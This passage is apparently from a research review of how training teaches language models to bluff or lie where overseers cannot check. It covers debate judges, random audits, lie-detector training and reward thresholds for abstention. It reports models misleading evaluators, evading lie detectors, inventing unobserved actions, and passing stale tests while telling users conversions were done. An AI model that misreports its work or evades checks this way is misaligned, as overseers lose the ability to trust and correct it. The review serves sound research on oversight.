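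In one of Roger's toy cases, the judge can read only Spanish. The model supports its answer with quotations from a large collection of texts, only a few of which are in Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the right answer convinces the judge completely, while a quotation in any other language leaves the judge at 50%. The model has no information about the judge's language limits, so it can't predict which quotations will convince the judge.

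Suppose the judge can read 5% of the quotations. Defending the right answer earns 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525 on average, and defending the wrong one earns no more than 0.5. The model's best policy is to always pick the right answer, even on the 95% of questions where the judge understands nothing. A judge deciding debates would have to guess on those questions and be right only 52.5% of the time overall.

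The argument fails if the model discovers that the judge reads only Spanish, because the true and false answers then both earn 0.5 on the other 95% of questions. Even before that, a difference of 0.025 is small, and training with noisy rewards might take a long time to pick it up.

Akbir Khan, first author on the debate experiment with science-fiction stories, objected in the comments on Roger's post that how convincing an argument is depends on the setting, and that without an opponent there is no reason to expect true arguments to be more convincing. One can write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who sees only one of them may accept it, having no chance to compare it with the other. If the false argument is more convincing, letting the model choose which side to argue is worse than assigning it a side at random, because a deceptive model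 will choose the false side every time.

Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable models, but thought experiments would have to show when the difference starts to matter. Khan's objection seems right for judges who lack skill. The Spanish-speaking judge is often uninformed but never fooled, so any effect the judge has on the reward favors the truth. Real judges make mistakes that favor falsehoods, and a model could learn to exploit those mistakes from the thousands of verdicts it sees in a long training run.

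### Random checks

An overseer can keep a model uncertain about which claims will be checked by choosing them at random. This also allows some checking of claims that would otherwise go unchecked, since an overseer who can't afford an expert for every claim may be able to afford one for one claim in ten.

Take the earlier illustration with unchecked claims earning as much as confirmed ones (u = 1), but with a penalty of L instead of 3. If the overseer checks each claim with probability c, a claim that the model holds with confidence p earns on average

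(1 − c) + c[p − L(1 − p)].

With checks on 10% of claims and a confidence of 20%, this is 0.9 + 0.1(0.2 − 0.8L), or 0.92 − 0.08L. The claim stops paying once the penalty exceeds 11.5. In general, the penalty has to exceed

L = (1 − c + cp) / [c(1 − p)].

| Share of claims checked | Penalty that stops claims held at 20% | Penalty that stops claims held below 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 3 |
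| 50% | 1.5 | 7 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 39 |
| 1% | 124 | 399 |
| 0% | none | none |

The penalties are this large mainly because they have to offset the reward of 1 that unchecked claims earn. If those claims earned nothing, the original penalty of 3 would still set the threshold at 75%.

In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, a rare check with a large penalty deters as well as a frequent check with a small one. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this by training small language models on the scores of a flawed reward model. On a random share of answers, they instead used the average score of two better reward models, and penalized the language model if the flawed score had been much too high. They varied how often they checked while keeping the expected penalty constant. Checking 20% of answers instead of 2% increased the trained model's win rate,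 as scored by judge models, by about 4 percentage points. Rare checks with severe penalties barely beat no checks.

Part of this difference comes from the design, because a checked answer gets a more accurate score as well as any penalty, so more frequent checks also improve the accuracy of the model's rewards. Large penalties can also be expected to lose some of their effect under GRPO, a common training method. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of K answers to the same question, and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. A huge penalty also increases that standard deviation, so the division offsets some of the penalty's size.

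*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the adjusted reward for a group of K answers cannot fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −3.75 for a group of 16. As the penalty on one answer grows, the adjusted rewards of the other fifteen approach +0.25, including those of any bluffs the overseer didn't check. So under this method, a penalty of 124 can't make up for checking only 1% of claims.

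Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which answers to check. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could cheat by supplying its own test function, which it did in 24% of its answers at the start. The real test suite, a stronger check, was available for about a third of the answers that passed. When they chose the answers to check at random, the model was cheating in 46 to 56% of its answers by the end of training. When they started with the problems where the fewest answers had passed, cheating fell almost to zero with about half as many checks. Training reinforces a cheating answer most when few other answers to the same problem earn the reward, so checking those problems first is the most effective way to reduce cheating.

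This targeted rule worked only when the penalty for cheating was harsher than the score for an ordinary failure. When cheating and failing scored the same, cheating spread to problems that the rule left unchecked, as skeptics would expect. Wang and colleagues found another sign of this when they checked only answers that one reward model scored much higher than another did. A small excess of answers fell just below the threshold for a check. In their study, random selection worked as well per check as targeting. The two studies may disagree about random checks because Li and colleagues' rule depends on how the other answers in a group do, which is harder for a model to control than the score of a single answer.

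Random checks did better in an experiment by Moya and colleagues, who trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Auditing every accepted answer and correcting the training accordingly brought correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter brought it to 95.2%.

Systems that check answers without training the model need some randomness for a similar reason. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a system in which cheap verifiers pass uncertain cases to an expensive one. The system also sends the expensive verifier a small random share of the answers that a cheap verifier would accept. Otherwise, an overly lenient verifier could go on accepting wrong answers undetected.

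All these experiments had a better check available, such as the real test suite or the full sequence of digits. If no one can ever check a claim, no penalty is large enough to deter the model from exploiting that, unless the model can't tell the claim from one the overseer might check.

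## Do models learn what their overseer can check?

As Bowkis and colleagues argued, a model can come to exploit its overseer's blind spots without representing the overseer. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the model must already produce the flawed output occasionally, and the overseer must reward it. Neither condition requires the model to know what the overseer can check.

An experiment could therefore find any of these:

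- The model makes more false claims where the overseer can't check them.
- The model's internal activations encode whether the overseer can check a claim, and this affects what the model says.
- The model can predict, when someone asks, which of its false claims the overseer would catch.

The difference matters when the overseer changes. If the overseer gained a new test, a model that can predict checks could adjust as soon as it was told about it, while a model that has only picked up habits would keep them. Most of the evidence so far concerns only behavior, the first item on the list.

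### Programs that passed the evaluators' tests

The best-known experiment appears in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

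Human judgments were too expensive to use during training, so the researchers imitated them. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of this task and the other on general human preferences. For the programs, they gave a reward of 1 for passing the two simplest tests, out of an average of 34 per problem, to mimic people in a pilot study who wrote about 2.4 simple tests for each program.

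People approved more outputs after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

| | Wrong outputs that people accepted: before | After | All judgments that were mistaken: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

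Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program got past the evaluator. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors they missed.

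When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the resulting model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the narrow check caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

Half of this evidence has since proved unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward models for the questions were not given the passage. The software had also cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough to answer the question. Because the model usually lacked the information to answer and its overseer couldn't check the answer, training could improve little besides how convincing the argument sounded. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever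 the question.

They then repeated the general-reward version with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy barely improved, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They had enough compute for only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

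The question-answering figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. The rerun doesn't isolate checkability either, because restoring the passage gave the model the knowledge to answer and the overseer the means to check. The programming result is more reliable, since two tests are a real check, though a narrow one. But Chandna and colleagues found that the software had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which could by itself explain some of the dense code.

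Wen and colleagues also examined the programming model's internals with a probe that detects deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly. It did little better than chance on the model's wrong programs. The probe detects signs that a program is bad, and a model that doesn't realize its program is wrong would show none. Such a model could still represent what the evaluators would test, but nobody probed for that. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had no idea what it was doing.

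### The shop assistant

Researchers have to know what information the model has to rule out honest mistakes. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop in which an AI assistant helps a user choose among three products. The user sees only the prices and asks about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The assistant has a table of features, and the researchers controlled whether the table listed that feature as present, listed it as absent or gave no information about it for the cheapest product.

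Researchers compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model, with a version trained to satisfy users, and counted how often each claimed the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the feature: before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Missing from the table | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The share of conversations with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Lang and colleagues' theorem about evaluators who see only part of what happened would lead us to expect this, because pleasing falsehoods did not lower the ratings users gave the assistant.

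The trained model hadn't simply become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the features and used the probability it put on "true" as its belief p. They then compared p with whether it told the user that the statement was true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of speech that is indifferent to truth, is

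BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model has a belief of 0.9 in two statements and 0.1 in two others. If it asserts the first two and denies the rest, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one likely statement and one unlikely one, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it asserts both likely statements and one unlikely one, r is about 0.58 and the index is 0.42. A model that reliably says the opposite of what it believes also scores 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285.

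The second and third rows differ in what the assistant knew. False assurances became very common in both, and somewhat more common where the assistant had no information than where it knew the feature was absent. This doesn't show that models bluff where nobody can check, because the user could see only the price. A claim about 5G was equally uncheckable whether the table marked it absent or gave no information. Testing the effect of checkability would require a comparison with a claim the user could recognize as false, such as a wrong price.

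### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) came closer to varying the check itself. A model gets background information and a question about it, and can answer truthfully or tell a lie that contradicts the background. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately, and the assistant's notes record that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. Because the model is given the truth, a false answer wouldn't come from ignorance.

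The overseer has two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie unless they know it is one, and expensive reviewers prefer the truth. The overseer uses a lie detector, a probe on a model's activations, to choose which answers go to an expensive reviewer. The researchers simulated the reviewers by scoring a truthful answer 1, a lie the detector missed 2, and a lie it caught −1. They generated preferences between answers from these scores and trained models on those preferences.

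| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught in the labeled data | Lies told after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The middle row is worth working through. If the detector catches a lie with probability d, the lie scores on average

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

Telling the truth scores 1, so lying scores higher on average only if d, the chance of being caught, is below one third. A model whose lies had a 57% chance of being caught would average 0.29 from lying, less than it would score by telling the truth. But the model lied almost every time, which makes sense only if training had moved it toward lies that the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave report that the dishonest models' lies got past the training detector nearly every time. This is the best evidence in this section that training can move a model toward false claims that a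 check misses, because the model knew the truth and the lies concerned the same facts throughout.

The differences between training methods suggest that models learn to lie through trial and error. GRPO trains a model on its own answers, whereas DPO trains it on pairs of answers written by someone else, so DPO never tests whether a new kind of lie from the model would work. DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, while GRPO models mostly became liars once the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of lies.

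Developers also usually penalize a model for drifting far from its starting point. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying toward zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. These results fit the account in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that training can reinforce only what the model already tries. They don't show that the model represented the detector or could have said which lies the detector would miss.

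Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend with size in the small models they compared. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (June 2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues extended the experiment to models of up to 405 billion parameters and found that larger models told fewer undetected lies. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion.

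That is encouraging, though 14% is still a lot of lies. The detector also works better on larger models because their activations separate honest from deceptive answers more cleanly, so the trend reflects both a better check and a more capable model.

The detectors also worked less well on data unlike what they were trained on. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on matching data wrongly flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers and 1.9% of a Qwen model's. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7 to 14% of the Llama model's and 43 to 67% of the Qwen model's. At such rates, the expensive reviewers read so many honest answers that the detector saves little. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that their setting is somewhat contrived, because anyone who read the background information could spot the lie without a detector.

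### Work that nobody watched

Users often can't see how a model arrived at its answer, and claims about that process are a natural place for bluffs. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). It found that o3 often invented actions that users couldn't observe. For example, the model said it had run code when it had no tool for doing so, and it defended the story when users questioned it. (OpenAI has since taken o3 out of production.)

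The model seems to have learned which false claims will go undetected. But Transluce also suggested a more ordinary explanation, that o3's reasoning was deleted between turns. If asked how it got its previous answer, the model would have no record to consult and might make up something plausible, as it does when asked for a birthday it doesn't know.

Models often claim to have carried out an algorithm exactly as written when they can't, and it's hard to tell from the answer alone whether the model is hallucinating, trying to please or lying. Its written reasoning can sometimes help. Halstead and Westover gave this kind of task to o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and asked for the result. They report that its reasoning on certain difficult requests frequently showed intentional deception. This is better evidence of deceit than the final answer, though it doesn't show that the model would have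 been honest if someone had been watching.

The most detailed account of overselling in everyday use is Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), by Ryan Greenblatt. He had mostly been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often for long research projects in which the models worked alone. The models stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without making it clear. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily grade.

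In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

Models that had skipped parts of a task usually admitted it at once when Greenblatt asked. That would be odd behavior for a strategic deceiver, since the admission exposes the deception. Claiming to have done everything and then answering honestly when asked looks more like a habit of making work sound finished. Greenblatt leans the same way. He thinks the models pursue the appearance of success through a jumble of learned habits and motivated reasoning, without coherent plans to deceive.

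He suspects that the habits come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose graders were easy to impress. If a grader penalizes visible failures but overlooks omissions, a model scores higher when it skips the parts it might get wrong and doesn't say so. But he also says that some of his examples could be failures of ability. A model may miss a flaw because it didn't check, or because another model's glowing write-up misled it. These explanations can all be partly right, and one user's experience can't show how much each contributes.

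Greenblatt's predictions offer a way to test the training explanation. For work about as hard to check and as close to the limits of the models' abilities as his is now, he put about 70% on the behavior being greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% on it being almost completely gone. But he thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is hardly easier than doing the work. If greater ability reduced the behavior equally on both kinds of task, that would count against the explanation. The year ends in April 2027.

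### Hard tasks and honest mistakes

Greenblatt's hardest-to-check tasks were often simply his hardest tasks, and that alone could produce much of what he saw. As an illustration, take a model that reports success on every task, with no regard for who is checking. It fails 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. The overseer can check 90% of its claims about easy tasks and 20% of its claims about hard ones. For 100 tasks of each kind:

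| | Claims the overseer can check | Claims it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90, of which 9 false | 10, of which 1 false |
| Hard tasks | 20, of which 10 false | 80, of which 40 false |
| Total | 110, of which 17% false | 90, of which 46% false |

The model's false claims are almost three times as common where the overseer can't check them, even though the model does not take checking into account.

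Training can strengthen the pattern, because GRPO reinforces a bluff most when few other answers in its group earn the reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* points out that on hard prompts, a flawed answer that the judge accepts is often the only one rewarded. In a group of sixteen, a lone rewarded answer gets an adjusted reward of 3.75. If eight of the sixteen earn the reward, each gets about 0.97. A successful bluff on a hard question can therefore be reinforced roughly four times as strongly, so a model can end up bluffing mainly on hard questions.

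*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed the overseer, training models with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each verifier scored answers against a list of criteria, and a separate panel of models also scored them as a reference. Under the weak verifier, reward rose sharply while the reference panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off.

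On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving, to 0.316. Both models trained on the same tasks, so task difficulty can't explain the difference. But the weak verifier could have made its model worse at everything, so we can't conclude from comparing the two models whether a single model treats checkable and unverifiable claims differently.

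Ignorance is the other confound, since a model that believes a falsehood makes the same claim as one that is lying. Researchers can address this by giving the model the facts, as Cundy and Gleave did, or by asking it separately what it believes. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) distinguishes a model's belief, or how likely it thinks a claim is to be true, from its commitment, or how firmly it would defend the claim. When models deceived, they asserted the claims firmly but reported low belief in them. A detector based on reported belief scored up to 0.99 when researchers had induced the deception, and 0.89 when it had arisen without instruction. This method would help to distinguish lying from incompetence in the cases Greenblatt describes, as long as models don't also learn to misreport their beliefs.

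*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) counts only lies about things the model demonstrably knew. Its benchmark puts models in customer-service roles where they have a reason to deceive, and varies how trusting the customer is at the start. The customer's trust strongly affected whether lies were detected and whether they worked, but had little effect on how often the models lied. A model that weighed its chances of being caught would presumably have lied less to suspicious customers. Trust is only a rough stand-in for the ability to check, but this is some evidence that models don't weigh those chances unprompted.

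### A direct test

A cleaner experiment would keep the claims fixed and vary only what the overseer can see. In the simulated shop, every product could have a battery life and a screen resolution, and the assistant would be given both figures. Researchers would train two copies of the same model to satisfy users. The first copy's users would see the price and battery life, and the second copy's users would see the price and resolution. Users would mark the assistant down for any falsehood they could see, and nobody would tell either copy what the users see.

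Suppose the copies ended up with these rates of false claims (the numbers are invented):

| | Battery life | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Users see battery life | 10% | 70% |
| Users see resolution | 60% | 20% |

Hiding either feature raises the rate of false claims about it by 50 points. Each feature appears once as visible and once as hidden, so the result can't be due to resolution being harder to describe or more tempting to exaggerate. It can't be due to ignorance either, because the assistant always has the true figure. A model that had only become less honest in general would make false claims about visible and hidden features equally often.

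Next, the researchers would ask each copy whether the user would notice if a claim were false. If the copies had learned about their own overseers, they should give opposite answers about battery life and resolution. The researchers should also ask the untrained model, since it may already predict that shoppers know some things better than others. They should not reward correct predictions, because that would teach the skill the test is meant to measure. A wrong prediction would be weaker evidence than a right one, because a model could have learned what its overseer can check and still answer incorrectly.

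Looking for an internal representation takes more care, because a probe could tell battery claims from resolution claims in either copy by topic alone. Researchers could instead use forty features, make a random half of them visible, train the probe on thirty and test it on the other ten. If the probe still picked out the visible ones, it would have found something more general than topic. Researchers would then have to alter that part of the activations and see whether the model's claims changed, since a model may represent something without using it.

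*Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) already implements parts of this design. It simulates a trading desk where two AI traders report their positions to a manager who never sees their actual trades. In one version, budgets depend on the real trades, so a false report gains nothing. In the other, the manager divides money according to the reports. The simulator records every trade, so researchers can tell which reports are false. But the experiment varies only whether lying can increase a trader's budget, not what the manager can check. Letting the manager see some of the trades would make it a test of checkability.

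*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) varies how an auditor chooses which claims to check. A model reports how much each of several factors influenced its answer, and the auditor verifies only some of the reports. If the auditor is more likely to check factors that the model calls important, the model can get more reward by calling an important factor irrelevant. A simulated agent that exactly maximized its reward did this for 36.9% of the factors. It reported all of them truthfully when the choice of what to audit didn't depend on its reports, and about 98% of them truthfully when only a tenth of the auditing was independent of them.

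Real language models adapted too when the prompt included a table of the rewards, but much less without it. So the models could exploit a check that someone had explained to them, but mostly didn't work it out in a single attempt. Training gives a model thousands of attempts, and the shop experiment would show what it learns from them.

The experiment could also show whether the first copy had only learned to exaggerate resolution or had learned to work out what its users could catch. After training, the researchers would tell it that users can now see the resolution too, and check its next answers before giving any new rewards. It would keep exaggerating in the first case and stop in the second.

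## What happens when an unverifiable claim is paid for or penalized

Even a model with no information about what its overseer can check will drift toward whichever answers are rewarded more. If unverifiable claims are rewarded too much, the model learns to bluff. If errors are penalized too heavily, it may stop answering, because "I don't know" is also a claim that an overseer usually can't check. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated the reward at which a model should start to prefer the unverifiable answer, then trained small models with rewards above and below it.

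### When bluffing earns more than trying

In their experiments, a model receives a reward of b for an unverifiable verdict, such as "correct" for a Python function, whether or not the verdict is true. For a verdict with a certificate, such as "buggy" with an input on which the function fails, the model receives r if the checker accepts the certificate and nothing if it rejects it. The checker accepts a fraction p of the model's certificates.

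On a buggy program, a bluff always earns a reward of b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p, or pr on average. Training should therefore favor bluffing when b > pr and honesty when pr > b.

GRPO reinforces answers that score above the average for their group. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the expected average is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Compared with this average,

- a bluff scores (n − k)/n × (b − pr),
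- an attempt scores k/n × (pr − b).

The two have opposite signs, and k does not affect which one is positive. A group with one bluff therefore pushes the model in the same direction as a group with seven, so even a small difference in reward can end with one answer replacing the other.

One of their models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, produced certificates that worked 73.5% of the time (p = 0.735). If a bluff and a proven bug both receive a reward of 0.3, an attempt to prove a bug averages 0.22. In a group of eight with two bluffs, each bluff then scores about 0.06 above the group average, and each attempt scores about 0.02 below it on average. Equal rewards therefore train this model to bluff. To prevent that, the reward for a proven bug, r, must exceed the reward for a bluff, b, divided by 0.735, or 1.36b. For a model whose certificates worked only 20% of the time,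 r would have to exceed 5b.

The same formula covers abstention, with "I don't know" as the unverifiable answer. Take a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three makes no difference to GRPO, since it raises the group's average by the same amount. "I don't know" then earns b = λ, and an answer earns r = 1 + λ if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Answering should win when p(1 + λ) > λ, which means

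λ < p/(1 − p).

This applies Chow's rule to the model's accuracy across all questions instead of its confidence in one answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model correctly answered 70.1% of the grade-school math problems it attempted, so it should switch to saying "I don't know" once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3.

### Seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the formula in seven conditions. They measured honesty on code by how often the model called a buggy program buggy, and on logic by how often it said that a goal didn't follow when it didn't. In mathematics, they measured how often the model answered the problem. They counted a run as collapsed if the measured rate ended at 20% or less, and as surviving if it ended at 60% or more.

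| Task and starting model | p | Highest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after practice | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after practice | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
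| Mathematics with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

("Practice" was the training described earlier that rewarded only valid certificates.)

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, a good result for a formula with no constants fitted to the data. Practice also moved the threshold as predicted. On three-level proofs with r = 1.39b, all three runs from the practiced model avoided collapse, while none of the three from the original model did. However, some of the threshold ranges are too wide to be informative. For code, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.95 to 2. In two conditions, models also stayed honest slightly below 1, where the formula predicts bluffing.

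### Certificates improve if a checker grades them

Honesty can recover in models that start below the threshold because p rises during training. Only valid certificates earn r, so training makes the model better at producing them. In four runs on two-level proofs that started at pr/b = 0.95, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. By then p had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b to about 1.06.

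To test whether the improvement was responsible, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. Each attempt received reward r with a probability of 0.77, whether or not its certificate was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but better certificates no longer increased it. All four lottery runs collapsed to 1% honesty or less. Across the nine pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed, while five of the runs with the checker survived and two ended in between.

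To test whether the checked models had stopped attempting problems they found hard, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the models' late attempts with the original model's record on the same problems. The checker accepted 12 percentage points more of the late attempts than of the original model's, and a shift to easier problems explained only about one of those points.

They describe this as a race between better certificates and more frequent bluffs. If attempts stop before p rises far enough, the checker has nothing left to reward and the collapse is permanent. They simulated this race to predict the outcomes of the runs on three-level proofs at pr/b = 0.92 before those runs had finished. The simulation gave each checked run a 4 to 13% chance of surviving 160 steps and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, and all three lottery runs collapsed.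 Six runs is a small sample, but a prediction made in advance is better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards.

In the mathematics task, the model with a penalty of 2.9 kept answering 94% of problems, although the penalty was above the formula's limit of 2.3. Within 40 steps, its accuracy had passed the 75% that this penalty requires. The model with a penalty of 9.4 needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77 to 80% before it stopped answering. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that whether accuracy rises enough before a model stops answering entirely also explains why one of Mohamadi and colleagues' models declined nearly everything for a while and then recovered, while another with a harsher penalty never recovered.

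### Lessons that spill over

Honesty often falls before it rises, even above the threshold. At pr/b = 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder initially called 66% of buggy programs buggy. That rate fell to 26% after ten steps and 0% after thirty, then rose to 39% by step 100. A developer who had stopped at step 30 would have concluded that the reward didn't work.

The cause is the correct programs in the training set. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training pushes the model toward it. The model doesn't keep its verdicts on the two kinds of program separate, so the push spills over onto buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step on code makes the model more honest only when

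pr/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × W_o/W_t.

Here p is weighted toward the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_o and W_t measure how many of those programs are correct and how many are buggy, and s is the strength of the spillover. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an update on a correct program moved the verdict on a buggy one 89% as far as an update on another buggy program did. W_o/W_t was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. Using the ordinary, unweighted p, pr/b had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start. As the model settles on "correct" for the correct programs, W_o shrinks and the threshold falls back toward 1.

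Leaving the correct programs out of training removed the dip. The model called 92% of buggy programs buggy after ten steps, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

Rewarding certified verdicts too heavily has a similar effect. At pr/b = 3, where a proven bug earned Qwen2.5-Coder about four times as much reward as "correct", the share of correct programs that it called correct fell from 80% to 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini it fell from 74% to 52%. At pr/b = 2, neither model ended up noticeably worse on correct programs than before training. On a correct program, "correct" always earned b and "buggy" earned nothing, because no input can reveal a bug that isn't there. The models were therefore learning to give up reward, which would not have been predicted from the incentives alone.

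Bottman and Oblomkov cite two similar results from other groups. In one, training a model against sycophancy raised the share of true statements it called false from 38.5% to 51.5%. In the other, training debuggers only on unit tests taught them to report bugs in working code.

### Starting generously, then cutting the reward

Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a high r under a real checker, which raises p and takes the model past the dip. The developer can cut r once the trained model's pr/b would stay above 1 at the lower reward.

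In one experiment on two-level proofs, a model trained for 100 steps at pr/b = 3. The reward was then cut to a level at which pr/b would have been 0.95 for the original model. By then p had risen to 0.87, so the trained model's ratio was 1.06. It stayed 89 to 99% honest for another 100 steps, without the deep dip seen in models trained at the lower reward throughout. On three-level proofs, where practice served as the generous phase, three runs stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78 to 82%. Models that started at the lower reward fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended at 20 to 47%.

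When a lottery replaced the checker in the generous phase, p didn't rise. After the cut, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%, so most of the benefit came from the practice. They tried the schedule only on the logic task, where too generous a reward did little harm. It would be more useful on code, where developers have a stronger reason not to keep r high.

### The truth is still there

On the probe that Bottman and Oblomkov fitted before training, a positive score means "it follows". On two-level proofs, the collapsed models' scores averaged between 22 and 27 for goals that do follow and between 2 and 13 for goals that don't. In models that ended honest, scores for goals that don't follow averaged between −9 and −18. In the collapsed models, training had moved the goals that don't follow across the probe's cutoff at zero, but their scores were still distinct from those of goals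 that do follow.

This supports calling the behavior bluffing, but the probe would be a poor lie detector. With its original cutoff, it misclassified 55 to 98% of the goals that don't follow, just as the models' answers did. A developer would need some goals with known answers to find the new cutoff.

All these experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and lasted 30 to 200 steps, on tasks much simpler than ordinary use. Every code run used a single random seed, as did most of the runs that set the ends of the table's ranges. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation. They calculate that including it would move the threshold on two-level proofs to about r = b. Comparing b with pr is a good starting point for setting a reward, but developers would have to measure the actual threshold on their own models.

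### How silence spreads

At the penalty of 9.4, the mathematics model responded "I don't know" to at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem the original model had solved in all eight attempts, which a model following Chow's rule would answer. Critics of penalties for wrong answers fear this outcome, in which a model stops answering even problems it can solve.

The arithmetic of a single group shows how it can start. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question and earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Standard GRPO gives these adjusted rewards:

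| Eight answers | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| 8 "I don't know" | – | – | 0 |

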